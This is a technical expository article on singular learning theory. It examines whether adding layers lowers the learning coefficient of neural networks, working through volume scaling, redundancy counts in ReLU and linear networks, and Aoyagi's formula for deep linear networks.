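# Does depth reduce the learning coefficient of deep neural networks, and could that explain their generalisation?

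## The learning coefficient and the claim about depth

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of numbers called weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The depth L of a network is its number of weight matrices, and its parameter count d is its total number of weights.

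The learning coefficient, λ, replaces the parameter count as the measure of complexity for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. It comes from singular learning theory, a part of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators. One conjecture is that extra layers make a network's weights more redundant, which lowers λ, and that deep networks therefore overfit (fit accidents of their training examples that do not recur in new data) much less than their size suggests.

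### What a parameter costs in classical theory

Statisticians have long compared models of different sizes with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which adds a penalty of (d/2) log n to the misfit of a model with d parameters on n examples. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 labelled training images, the penalty is about 5.4 million, or 108 per image. If the images fall into ten classes, guessing uniformly at random has a misfit of only log 10, or about 2.3, per image. Guessing would therefore score better than the network under the BIC, however well the network fitted.

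Networks with more parameters than training examples predict well on new data even though they could memorise the training set. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recalls two results of Zhang and colleagues: large networks reach zero training error even when the labels are random, and a two-layer network needs only 2n + k parameters to fit any labelling of n points in k dimensions. Bounds on test error based on parameter counts are uninformative for such networks.

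Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that anyone who trusted the BIC would almost never choose a deep network. They argue that the BIC is mistaken here because its derivation is valid only for what statisticians call regular models, and neural networks are not regular.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y|x, w) for an output y given an input x, one for each setting w of the parameters. A network becomes a statistical model when we add a normally distributed random error to its value f(x, w). The data come from a true distribution q(y|x), and the true function is the function that gives its outputs before noise is added. The true function is realisable if the network computes it exactly for some setting of w.

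The Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) measures how far the network's distribution p(y|x, w) is from the true distribution q(y|x). It is the average of log[q(y|x)/p(y|x, w)] over data drawn from q, and is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With noise of unit variance, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true function. K(w) differs from the network's expected loss only by a constant, so "loss" refers to either below.

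Classical theory assumes that the model is identifiable, meaning that different weight settings always give different functions, and that its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the weights change. Its (i, j) entry is the average product of the derivatives of log p(y|x, w) with respect to w_i and w_j. At a weight setting that computes the true function, it equals the Hessian of K, which is the matrix of K's second derivatives. A model with both properties is regular, and ordinary linear regression is the standard example. A model that lacks at least one of them is singular.

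The smallest two-layer network, f(x) = abx with weights a and b, is already singular. If the true function is 6x, every pair of weights on the curve ab = 6 computes it, including (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−4, −1.5). Moving along the curve leaves K at zero, so K has no curvature in that direction and its Hessian has determinant zero. The derivation of the BIC approximates K by a quadratic around a single best point and divides by the square root of that determinant, which for this network means dividing by zero.

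Realistic networks have the same defect on a larger scale. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Doubling every weight into a ReLU unit and halving every weight out of it doesn't change the network's output. Murfet and colleagues note that for feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting. This holds even with one hidden layer, so shallow networks are singular too, and any effect of depth must come from the amount and kind of degeneracy.

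Rescaling is also a less interesting source of degeneracy. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, says that if such ever-present symmetries were the only degeneracies, they would be a technicality. The theory is substantive because different regions of the parameter space have different degeneracies, depending on how the weights there model the data.

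### Defining λ by volume

Singular learning theory replaces the count of parameters by a measurement of volume. Fix a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a whole number, at least 1. The exponent is the learning coefficient. Algebraic geometers know the same number as the real log canonical threshold, and much of the literature uses that name or its initials, RLCT.

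Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret the law in terms of information. Specifying a good weight setting to within tolerance ε takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, up to a constant, and when m = 1 each further halving of ε takes about λ more bits. When λ is small, good settings remain plentiful even at a strict tolerance.

They illustrate the law with two losses, each with two weights. For w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1, which matches the d/2 of any regular model, since d = 2 here.

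For w1²·w2⁴ the loss is zero along both axes, and the good settings form a cross-shaped region around them. Take the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1. At a given w2, the condition w1²·w2⁴ < ε allows |w1| up to √ε/w2², or up to 1 if that is smaller. The cap of 1 applies while |w2| is below ε^(1/4). In one quarter of the square, the strip under the cap has area ε^(1/4), and the rest contributes the integral of √ε/w2² from ε^(1/4) to 1, which is ε^(1/4) − √ε. Adding these and multiplying by four gives

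V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε.

As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the cross has an area of 0.76, almost a fifth of the whole square. Dividing ε by another 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000 but the cross's by only about 10.

The multiplicity m exceeds 1 when two directions tie for the smallest exponent. When the true function is zero, the two-weight network f(x) = abx has loss a²b², up to a constant factor. The same kind of integral then gives an area of order √ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as Levine works out. The logarithm makes the area of good settings somewhat larger than it would be with the exponent alone.

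All three examples follow a general rule. If the loss is a single product of even powers, w1^(2k₁)·w2^(2k₂)·…, then λ is the smallest 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of weights that attain it. Other losses first need new coordinates u in which they take this form. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist for analytic losses. The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor that behaves like a product of powers u_j^(h_j), so λ becomes the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) (Aoyagi, 2025, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*).

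For the disc, put w1 = u1 and w2 = u1·u2. The loss becomes u1²(1 + u2²), the change of variables multiplies volumes by |u1|, and the recipe gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the direct count. For networks of realistic size, finding the right coordinates is very hard. Lau and colleagues note that exact values are known for only a few families of models.

In the mildest singular cases, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss curves. Murfet's example in the interview with Filan is a loss with ten weights that is a sum of only eight squares, so two weights are free and λ is 8/2 = 4. Counting curved directions fails for w1²·w2⁴. Every second derivative vanishes at the origin, so the count there is zero, although the loss depends on both weights. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, uses a loss of this sort to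 argue that volume is the right way to define effective dimension.

### Local and global values

The local learning coefficient is the same exponent measured only in a small neighbourhood of one weight setting. It can differ between settings that fit perfectly. For the loss w1²·w2⁴, it is 1/2 at (0, ½), where the loss is close to w1²/16, and 1/4 at (½, 0), where the loss is close to w2⁴/4. The global λ is the smallest local value among the global minima, here 1/4, because the region with the smallest exponent makes up nearly all of V(ε) once ε is small. Training ends at one weight setting, so estimates on trained networks approximate the local value there, which can be larger than the global one.

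Unlike d/2, λ also depends on the true function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that blends two functions, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). If f₁ is the true function, the best weight is 1, the loss near it is quadratic, and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the best weight is 0, the loss near it grows like w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. The architecture is the same in both cases, so a claim about how λ changes with depth has no definite meaning unless it specifies the true function.

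### Two results of Watanabe

The free energy of a Bayesian model is the negative logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the training data. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a distribution over weight settings chosen before seeing any data, and the probability in question is an average over that prior. Low free energy means that the model, taken as a whole, anticipated the data well. Watanabe proved, under technical conditions, that for n examples the free energy equals

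n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where L_n(w₀) is the average training loss at an optimal weight setting w₀. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the BIC. A rough argument shows why the volume exponent turns up. With n examples one cannot tell apart weight settings whose divergence from the truth is below about 1/n. The prior probability of that set is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

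Watanabe's other result is about prediction. After seeing the data, the Bayesian reweights all the settings by how well they fit and averages their predictions using these new weights, which form the posterior distribution. When the true function is realisable, the expected test error of this averaged prediction, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence above the minimum, is λ/n plus terms that vanish faster than 1/n. The multiplicity does not affect the leading term. Realisability also guarantees that λ is at most d/2, so a singular model never does worse by this measure than a regular one with the same number of parameters.

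Both results concern Bayesian averages over many weight settings, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, returns a single setting. Murfet and colleagues report that the error for a single best-fitting setting is C/n, where the constant C is generally larger than λ in singular models. Neither result shows how well λ/n describes a network trained by gradient descent.

### Where the conjecture comes from

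The conjecture is that adding layers makes a network less identifiable, which lowers its learning coefficient λ, which in turn improves generalisation (lowers error on new data). It seems to have come from separate remarks, each covering part of this chain.

The remark closest to the whole claim is in an appendix by Lau and colleagues on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and multiply the input by a product of weight matrices. They repeat their suggestion that trained networks are less complex than they seem. If that is true, they write, it is "natural to expect" deep networks to have a more degenerate loss landscape, meaning one where good parameters fill more volume. They do not say that each added layer increases the degeneracy, and by "deep networks" they may mean little more than modern neural networks in general.

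Only a later plot compares depths. It shows that the exact λ of randomly drawn deep linear networks falls as the number of hidden layers rises, but the networks also differ in width and true function. The researchers expect the learning coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting, but write that it is unknown whether its connection with generalisation holds there.

Murfet and colleagues had earlier made a related argument that did not involve adding layers. They argued that deep networks are highly singular, so λ may be far below d/2, in which case a deep network can have a low free energy despite its size. This would fit with the success of deep networks in practice. They compare λ with the parameter count of the same network. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an essay for a wider audience, argues that symmetries among the weights lower a network's effective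 dimension, and that networks with lower effective dimension generalise further. It too makes no claim about depth. Its author names the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as the biggest source of doubt, and concedes that the true function is never realisable in real-world systems.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain generalisation in neural networks.

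The middle step in the chain is also unresolved, at least outside special cases. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) states the λ log n and λ/n laws for networks that train their hidden layer as well as their output layer. It adds that how λ depends on the size of the learning machine is unknown, although an algorithm for computing λ exists in principle. If the general effect of size is unknown, we cannot derive the effect of depth directly from the theory.

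### Three claims about depth

"Depth reduces the learning coefficient" can mean at least three things. The ratio claim is that λ becomes a smaller fraction of d/2 as a network gains layers and the true function stays fixed. The absolute claim is that λ itself falls. The fixed-budget claim is that, among networks with the same parameter count, deeper ones have a smaller λ.

Each added layer brings new weights, so d rises with depth and the absolute claim implies the ratio claim. The converse is false. If λ stays below some fixed bound however many layers are added, then λ/(d/2) goes to zero as d grows, whether λ itself falls, stays constant or rises towards the bound.

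The two-weight network can be extended to L layers without changing λ. Suppose a network multiplies its input by L numbers in a row, f(x) = w1·w2···wL·x, and the true function is 6x. With one layer, the loss is a parabola and λ = 1/2. With L layers, the weights that fit the true function exactly form a smooth surface, and the loss rises in only one direction away from it, so λ is still 1/2. It stays the same because each new layer adds one weight and also one direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. Since the parameter count d is L, the ratio of λ to d/2 is 1/L.

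The same calculation applies to every model whose loss is locally a sum of squares. In these models, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of free directions. A new layer lowers λ only if it adds more free directions than weights, so it must also free some of the existing weights. Redundancy among the new weights alone is enough to lower λ relative to the number of weights, but not to lower λ itself. A less identifiable model therefore does not necessarily have a smaller λ.

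A result in Aoyagi gives the same behaviour for wider linear networks. Let r be the rank of the true linear map, roughly the number of independent directions that survive it. If at least one layer of units has exactly r of them, then

λ = (r·(input width + output width) − r²)/2,

whatever the number and width of the other layers. (Bias terms, constants added at each layer, raise λ by half the output width, again independently of depth.) Take ten inputs, ten outputs, a true map of rank 3 and a hidden layer of three units. The formula gives λ = (60 − 9)/2 = 25.5. Now insert further hidden layers of ten units each:

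| Weight matrices (L) | Parameters (d) | d/2 | λ | λ as a share of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 25.5 | 85% |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 25.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 860 | 430 | 25.5 | 6% |
| 100 | 9,860 | 4,930 | 25.5 | 0.5% |

In this family, the ratio claim holds strongly but the absolute claim is false. With a million examples, the BIC penalty for the ten-matrix network would be about 5,900, while the correct leading term, λ log n, is about 350. This explains why the extra parameters do so little harm to a Bayesian learner. But the expected test error is 25.5/n to leading order in every row, because it depends on λ rather than the ratio, so a learner with 100 matrices does no better than one with two.

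So the ratio claim can at most explain why depth is harmless. Explaining why a deeper network would predict better than a shallower one that also computes the true function requires λ itself to fall with depth.

The fixed-budget claim avoids the difficulty just described. When d is the same for every network in the comparison, the ratio and λ itself always rank the networks in the same order. But this introduces another difficulty, because adding layers means making others narrower, so depth and width change together. For example, the three-matrix network in the table has 160 weights, hidden layers of three and ten units, and λ = 25.5. A two-matrix network with a single hidden layer of eight units also has 160 weights, but Aoyagi's general formula gives it λ = 40 for the same true function. The two-matrix network in the first row of the table has only 60 weights and also has λ = 25.5. The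 lower λ in this example therefore comes from the narrow layer of three units, and the third matrix does not reduce it further.

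## How added layers make parameters redundant

Where the loss is locally a sum of squares, a new layer lowers the learning coefficient λ only if it adds more free directions than weights. The number of free directions it adds depends on whether a nonlinear function separates it from adjacent layers, and on how much of the network is needed to represent the true function.

### Linear layers

If two consecutive weight matrices W1 and W2 meet in a layer of H units with no activation function between them, they can be replaced by CW1 and W2C⁻¹, for any invertible H × H matrix C, without changing the output. This is because W2C⁻¹CW1 equals W2W1. The H² entries of C can vary independently, so the weights have H² free directions.

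A deep linear network with L matrices of size H × H has L − 1 such meeting points. If it computes a full-rank map, it has exactly (L − 1)H² free directions, because every matrix but the last can be any invertible matrix, and the required product then fixes the last. The data can determine only H² combinations of the LH² weights, one for each entry of the product. Each added layer brings H² new weights and H² new free directions, so it is wholly redundant. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that full-rank linear layers "do not cost anything" in effective parameters. So λ stays at H²/2 at every depth, and adding layers again reduces it only relative to the number of weights.

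Some of this linear redundancy remains in practical networks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention heads to carry information between positions in a text. Each head applies a value matrix and then an output matrix, and only the product of the two affects the head's output. Bushnaq and colleagues count k² free directions for a head of dimension k. A head of dimension 64 in a model 768 units wide therefore has 4,096 free directions among the 98,304 weights of the two matrices, or about 4%.

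### What remains after a ReLU

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the substitution works for all inputs only if ReLU(Cz) = C·ReLU(z) for every vector z. This equation fails if C mixes two neurons. For example, the ReLU of the sum of 3 and −2 is 1, but the sum of their ReLUs is 3. The only invertible matrices that satisfy this equation multiply each neuron by a positive number, reorder the neurons, or do both.

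Rescaling gives one free direction per neuron, so a hidden layer of width H now has H free directions instead of H². Reordering the neurons adds none, because the orderings are separate points in weight space with no path of equivalent settings between them. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orderings, roughly 10^158. These can multiply the volume V(ε) by a constant, but they don't affect the exponent λ. They change the free energy by at most log(100!), about 364, per layer, and this amount does not grow with the number of examples.

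### Synchronised, inactive and duplicate neurons

The rule for C is less strict when the inputs do not produce every combination of signs. If a block of k neurons in a layer always switches on and off together, the ReLU treats them all alike, and C can mix them. Bushnaq and colleagues show that such a block has k² free directions if its incoming weights are linearly independent. Ordinary rescaling is the case k = 1. A layer of 100 neurons has 100 free directions if they all fire differently, 1,000 if they form ten blocks of ten, and 10,000 if they all fire together, in which case the layer is effectively linear.

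A neuron is inactive if it contributes nothing to the output. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect, and small changes to its incoming weights leave it inactive. In a network of width 100, all 200 of its weights are therefore free to vary, whereas an active neuron's weights can vary in only one direction without changing the output.

A neuron is also inactive when its outgoing weights are zero, and its incoming weights can then take any value. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give the example of a network that computes γ + δ·s(α + βx), where s is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the true function is the constant 1/2, the network matches it with γ = 1/2 and δ = 0, whatever the values of α and β. If the true function is a non-constant sigmoid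 curve, the data determine all four weights up to a reflection of the curve.

Duplicate neurons have proportional incoming weights, so their outputs are proportional too, and the next layer can shift weight from one to the other without changing the network's output. More generally, Bushnaq and colleagues show that every linear relation among a layer's outputs adds one free direction in parameter space for each neuron in the next layer. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes a less obvious case. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them is free, because on every input at least one of them outputs zero.

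All these counts require exact redundancy. Trained neurons seldom fire on exactly the same inputs, and because λ is a limit as the tolerance ε goes to zero, even slight differences affect it. A network can therefore have many nearly redundant weights and still have a λ close to d/2. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. While ε is far above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/4). Far below c⁴ it shrinks like ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For c = 0.01 the change happens at a loss of around 10⁻⁸, which may be too small to detect with a finite dataset. They therefore propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit.

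### Networks that use every neuron

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's functional dimension as the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. This number varies across weight settings within the same architecture, and its largest value determines the least redundancy the architecture can have.

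Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, found this largest value for almost every fully connected ReLU architecture. If the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, it is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The only redundancy is that each hidden neuron can be rescaled, which gives one free direction per neuron.

A ReLU network with ten 100 × 100 weight matrices has 100,000 weights and nine hidden layers. It has 900 free directions, or 0.9% of the total, while a linear network of the same size has 90,000. With L matrices of size H × H, the proportion for the ReLU network is (L − 1)/(LH), which hardly changes as the network gets deeper and always stays below 1/H. If the inputs are varied enough that moving the weights in any of the remaining directions changes the output, the local learning coefficient at such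 a setting is 49,550, compared with a d/2 of 50,000.

The proof reconstructs the weights from the function the network computes. Each ReLU neuron creates a crease in the input space, where the slope of the output changes. The creases of the first layer are flat, and those of later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. The bends therefore show which neuron comes first, and the changes of slope give the weights. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which every crease crosses all those of the adjacent layers and all the crossings remain visible in the network's output. Small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement, so it holds on an open set of weight settings. With a hidden layer of width one, later creases cannot cross in this way, and the theorem does not settle that case.

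An open set may still be a small part of the weight space. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set where two neurons are always active, in networks with at least two hidden layers and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Together, these two neurons have four free directions instead of two, consistent with the k² rule, even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function. The theorem also assumes that we know the function at every input, but a dataset covers only some inputs. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which a deep ReLU network's outputs on a finite set of inputs determine its weights locally, up to rescaling and reordering.

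Depth makes a network more likely to have at least some extra redundancy. In experiments with randomly initialised networks, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick found that the probability of having no symmetries beyond rescaling and reordering falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as width and input dimension increase together. But a single extra symmetry is enough for a network to count as redundant, so this probability doesn't measure how much redundancy there is. If each layer independently had a 5% chance of containing an extra symmetry, a 100-layer network would have only a 0.6% chance of containing none, yet on average just five layers would be affected. The experiments also tested only random weights, and training may create or remove redundancy.

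### Layers that the true function does not need

A shallower network usually cannot compute a function that uses every neuron of a ten-matrix network, so the count of one free direction per neuron does not describe what happens when a network gains layers and the true function stays fixed. Grillo and Montúfar prove a version of this: for most architectures, there is an open set of weight settings whose functions no shallower network can compute with generic weights, however wide it is. But if a two-matrix network can compute the true function, a ten-matrix network has more layers than it needs.

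A spare ReLU layer can be as redundant as a linear one. Suppose a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 100 outputs computes the true function and uses all its neurons. It has 20,000 weights, 100 of them redundant through rescaling. A new layer of 100 neurons inserted after the hidden layer receives no negative values, because its inputs have already passed through a ReLU. If all the new weights are positive, the new layer's own ReLU has no effect, and the layer simply multiplies its inputs by a matrix C. The next matrix can undo this by absorbing C⁻¹. This works for every invertible C with positive entries, so the new layer adds 10,000 weights and 10,000 directions in which the weights can change without changing the function.

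Eight such insertions again produce the ten-matrix network, but with 80,100 free directions instead of 900. That leaves 19,900 other directions, as many as in the two-matrix network, so at these settings added depth does not change the local learning coefficient.

Spare width has a similar effect. Suppose the true function needs only ten neurons in each of the nine hidden layers and the inputs are non-negative, like the brightness values of an image. Negative incoming weights switch off the other 90 neurons in each layer, and every weight into or out of those neurons is free. That leaves 2,800 weights (1,000 + 800 + 1,000) connecting the inputs, working neurons and outputs, and rescaling makes 90 of these redundant. If the small network has no further redundancy, 97,290 directions are free.

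| Network with ten 100 × 100 matrices | Free directions | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, full-rank true map | 90,000 | 90% |
| ReLU, true function uses every neuron | 900 | 0.9% |
| ReLU, true function needs only two matrices | 80,100 | 80.1% |
| ReLU, true function needs ten neurons per hidden layer | 97,290 | 97.3% |

The three ReLU rows have the same depth and number of weights, and differ only in the true function. Large redundancy in a nonlinear network comes mainly from the target being simpler than the network, and spare neurons in a shallow network produce it too. If a network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and the true function needs only ten, then by the same reasoning 18,010 of its 20,000 weights are free. Adding layers is one way to give a network more capacity than its task requires. This supports the ratio claim when the task stays the same, but these counts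 give no reason to expect λ itself to fall.

The insertion argument also relies on the ReLU being exactly linear for positive inputs. Tanh is not linear on any interval, so a tanh layer cannot in general pass on its input in a form that the next matrix can restore.

### A theorem for monomial activations

No theorem lists all the weight settings with extra redundancy in ReLU networks. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete list for networks whose activation raises each number to a fixed power, z^r. The output of these networks is a polynomial in the inputs, so they can be analysed with algebra.

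Write d_0, …, d_L for the widths of the layers from input to output. For large enough r, the functions that the network can compute form a set of dimension

d_L + Σ d_i(d_{i−1} − 1), summed over i from 1 to L.

Multiplying this out gives the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, the same count as for ReLU networks. At a typical setting of the weights, rescaling is again the only continuous way to change them without changing the function. If a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by c, its output is multiplied by c^r, and dividing its outgoing weights by c^r restores the function.

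Kohn and colleagues then ask where the redundancy exceeds this minimum. They use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the function with respect to the weights, whose rank counts the directions that change the function to first order. Let D be the width of the widest layer after the input. They prove that if

r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

the Jacobian falls below its usual rank exactly where one can remove a hidden neuron without changing the function. Such a neuron is either inactive, with all its incoming or all its outgoing weights zero, or a duplicate, with incoming weights proportional to another neuron's.

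One half of the theorem is easy to prove. A removable neuron in layer j adds at least min(d_{j−1}, d_{j+1}) − 1 free directions, and the Jacobian is zero along each of them. The other half rules out parameter settings where the Jacobian loses rank for any other reason. Some functions do lose rank without a free direction. For example, the derivative of w³ is zero at w = 0, although every change in w changes w³. In a monomial network, losing rank without a removable neuron would require certain polynomials containing very high powers to cancel exactly. Kohn and colleagues rule this out with Mason's theorem, a result about sums of polynomials that corresponds to the abc conjecture for whole numbers.

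The condition on r requires much higher powers than practical networks use. In the smallest interesting case, with two matrices and a width of two, r must exceed 18, and with ten matrices and a width of 100 it must exceed roughly 8 × 10³⁶. The dimension formula needs only r > 4D(D − 1), but that is still 39,600 for a width of 100. These thresholds are sufficient for the proofs, and the results may well hold for smaller powers. However, common activations such as the ReLU grow only in proportion to their input. Kohn and colleagues warn that ReLU networks may not follow such a simple rule, and the always-active neurons described by Grillo and Montúfar are a case where they do not.

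The theorem also cannot show how λ changes with depth for a fixed true function. A monomial network with L matrices computes polynomials in which every term has degree r^(L−1). When r is at least two, adding a layer changes this degree, so the deeper network cannot compute the same function unless that function is zero. The theorem therefore explains only where redundancy lies within one architecture. Kohn and colleagues read the theorem as a mathematical view of why networks favour simple functions, since parameter settings with removable neurons have a lower-rank Jacobian and tend to have a smaller local learning coefficient. They do not analyse training, so the theorem does not establish that gradient descent finds those settings.

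### Skip connections

Very deep networks usually have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In the simplest version, a layer turns the vector h into h + ReLU(Wh). Orhan and Pitkow (2018) argue in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* that this removes several of the degeneracies described above. In a plain network, a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero outputs nothing, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. With a skip connection, the neuron still passes on the value from the layer below, so its outgoing weights matter. Two neurons with identical incoming weights are also no longer duplicates, because each carries a different value from the layer below.

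Orhan and Pitkow support the argument with simplified models and experiments on deep networks trained on real data. They see removing degeneracy as an advantage because degenerate regions slow training. If they are right, a change that makes very deep networks trainable also removes some of the degeneracy that the conjecture about depth relies on.

Skip connections also reduce the freedom to rescale. They copy each neuron's value forward unchanged, so a neuron can be rescaled only together with its counterparts in all the other layers. If the first and last of the ten matrices have no skip connection around them, the network has 100 rescaling directions, compared with the plain network's 900, and adding a layer does not add more.

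Whole layers can still be redundant. In the same network, the values h are never negative after the first ReLU, so a layer with only negative weights outputs zero and the skip connection passes h on unchanged. All 10,000 weights in that layer can then vary without affecting the network's output, as long as they stay negative. Added layers can therefore lower the ratio of λ to d/2 even in a very deep residual network, if the true function can be represented without them.

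Practical residual networks usually place two or more matrices inside each skip connection. The neurons between those matrices have no skip connection, so they can still be rescaled separately, inactive or duplicated. How much redundancy remains depends on the design. Kohn and colleagues list residual networks among the important architectures whose critical points (the settings where the Jacobian loses rank) nobody has fully classified.

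## Exact values for deep linear networks

In deep linear networks, λ can fall as the network gains layers, even though counting free directions at typical weight settings gave no reason to expect this. The global λ is the smallest local value, so one favourable region of the weight space can determine it. Aoyagi's formula for this smallest value shows that the absolute claim is true in some cases. If all layers have the same width and the rank of the true map is at least two below that width, λ falls as the network gains matrices. It always falls by less than half, and it stops falling at a finite depth.

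### One weight per layer

The network f(x) = w1·w2···wL·x has λ = 1/2 at every depth when the true function is 6x. If the true function is zero, the loss is (w1·w2···wL)², up to a constant factor, which is zero when any weight is zero. The optimal settings form L hyperplanes that all pass through the origin. By the rule for products of even powers, each weight contributes an exponent of 1/2. So λ is still 1/2 at every depth, but the multiplicity m rises to L because all L weights give the same exponent.

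The multiplicity can have a large effect on volume. If every weight lies between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.0001, the product of the weights must be smaller than 0.01 in size. Weights that satisfy this fill 1% of the available volume with one layer, 5.6% with two, 51% with five and 98% with ten. Under a uniform prior on these weights, a ten-layer network is therefore nearly certain to have a slope close to zero. This helps only because the true slope is zero, as slopes larger than 0.01 in size have just 2% of the prior probability between them.

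The volumes for this model also show that the leading term of the volume law is accurate only when log(1/ε) is much larger than 2L. For ten layers, ε must be far below 2 × 10⁻⁹. For a Bayesian learner with enough data, the expected test error is 1/(2n) to leading order at every depth.

The loss along a single direction gives the wrong exponent here because it ignores volume. If all the weights equal t, the loss is t^(2L), which on its own would imply λ = 1/(2L). *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes this mismatch in networks with one weight per layer, and recovers the correct value of 1/2 by taking the L crossing sheets together. Accounting for volume also gives 1/2. The settings at a distance of about t from the origin fill a shell whose volume grows like t^(L−1), so h = L − 1 and k = L in the formula (h + 1)/(2k).

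The value 1/(2L) is correct for a different network, in which all L layers share one weight and f(x) = w^L·x. If the true function is zero, the loss is w^(2L), and no other directions add low-loss volume. This network has only one parameter, whatever its depth, so the ratio, absolute and fixed-budget claims all hold for it, but only when the true function is zero. If the true function is 6x, the loss is quadratic around the best weight and λ is 1/2 at every depth.

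In small nonlinear networks whose layers repeat the same weights, λ can also decrease with depth. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows this for polynomial networks, using an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. Recurrent networks reuse weights in this way, but each layer of an ordinary deep network has its own.

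### Aoyagi's formula

In wider linear networks, λ depends on the widths of the layers and on the rank r of the true map. Here, a layer means a layer of units, including the input and the output, so a network with L matrices has L + 1 layers. Every layer must have at least r units for the network to compute the true map. A layer's excess width is its number of units minus r.

Only the narrowest layers enter the formula. The selection starts with the two layers that have the smallest excess widths, then adds the others in increasing order until the next layer's excess width is greater than S/ℓ. At each step, S is the sum of the excess widths selected so far, and ℓ is the number of selected layers minus one.

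Write Q for the sum of the squares of the selected excess widths. For networks without bias terms, Aoyagi's result is

λ = (r·(input width + output width) − r²)/2 + (S²/ℓ − Q)/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

where a is the remainder when ℓ divides S, or ℓ itself if there is no remainder. The term containing a in the formula for λ is a rounding correction, and it never exceeds ℓ/16.

The first term of λ is half the number of independent parameters in a matrix of rank r, which is the λ a learner would have if it knew the rank in advance. This term doesn't depend on depth. The other terms are added because the layers are wider than the true map needs, so depth can affect λ only through them. They vanish if some layer has exactly r units, which is why λ stayed at 25.5 in the networks with a hidden layer of three units and a true map of rank 3. With a single matrix, the selection consists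 of the input and output layers, and the formula reduces to half the number of weights, as it should for a regular model.

### Why extra matrices can lower λ

In *Geometry of the fibers of the multiplication map*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) explain the formula geometrically by showing that λ is half the codimension of the set of optimal weights. The codimension is the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy to compute the true map. If the set has several parts, the part with the fewest conditions determines λ.

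In general, half the codimension of the optimal set is only an upper bound on λ, because the loss can also be unusually flat around that set. For example, when the true function is zero, the shared-weight network's optimal set is the single point w = 0, which has codimension 1, but λ is 1/(2L) instead of 1/2. For deep linear networks with separate weights, λ always equals the upper bound, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". So when depth lowers λ in these networks, it does so by reducing the number of conditions on the weights.

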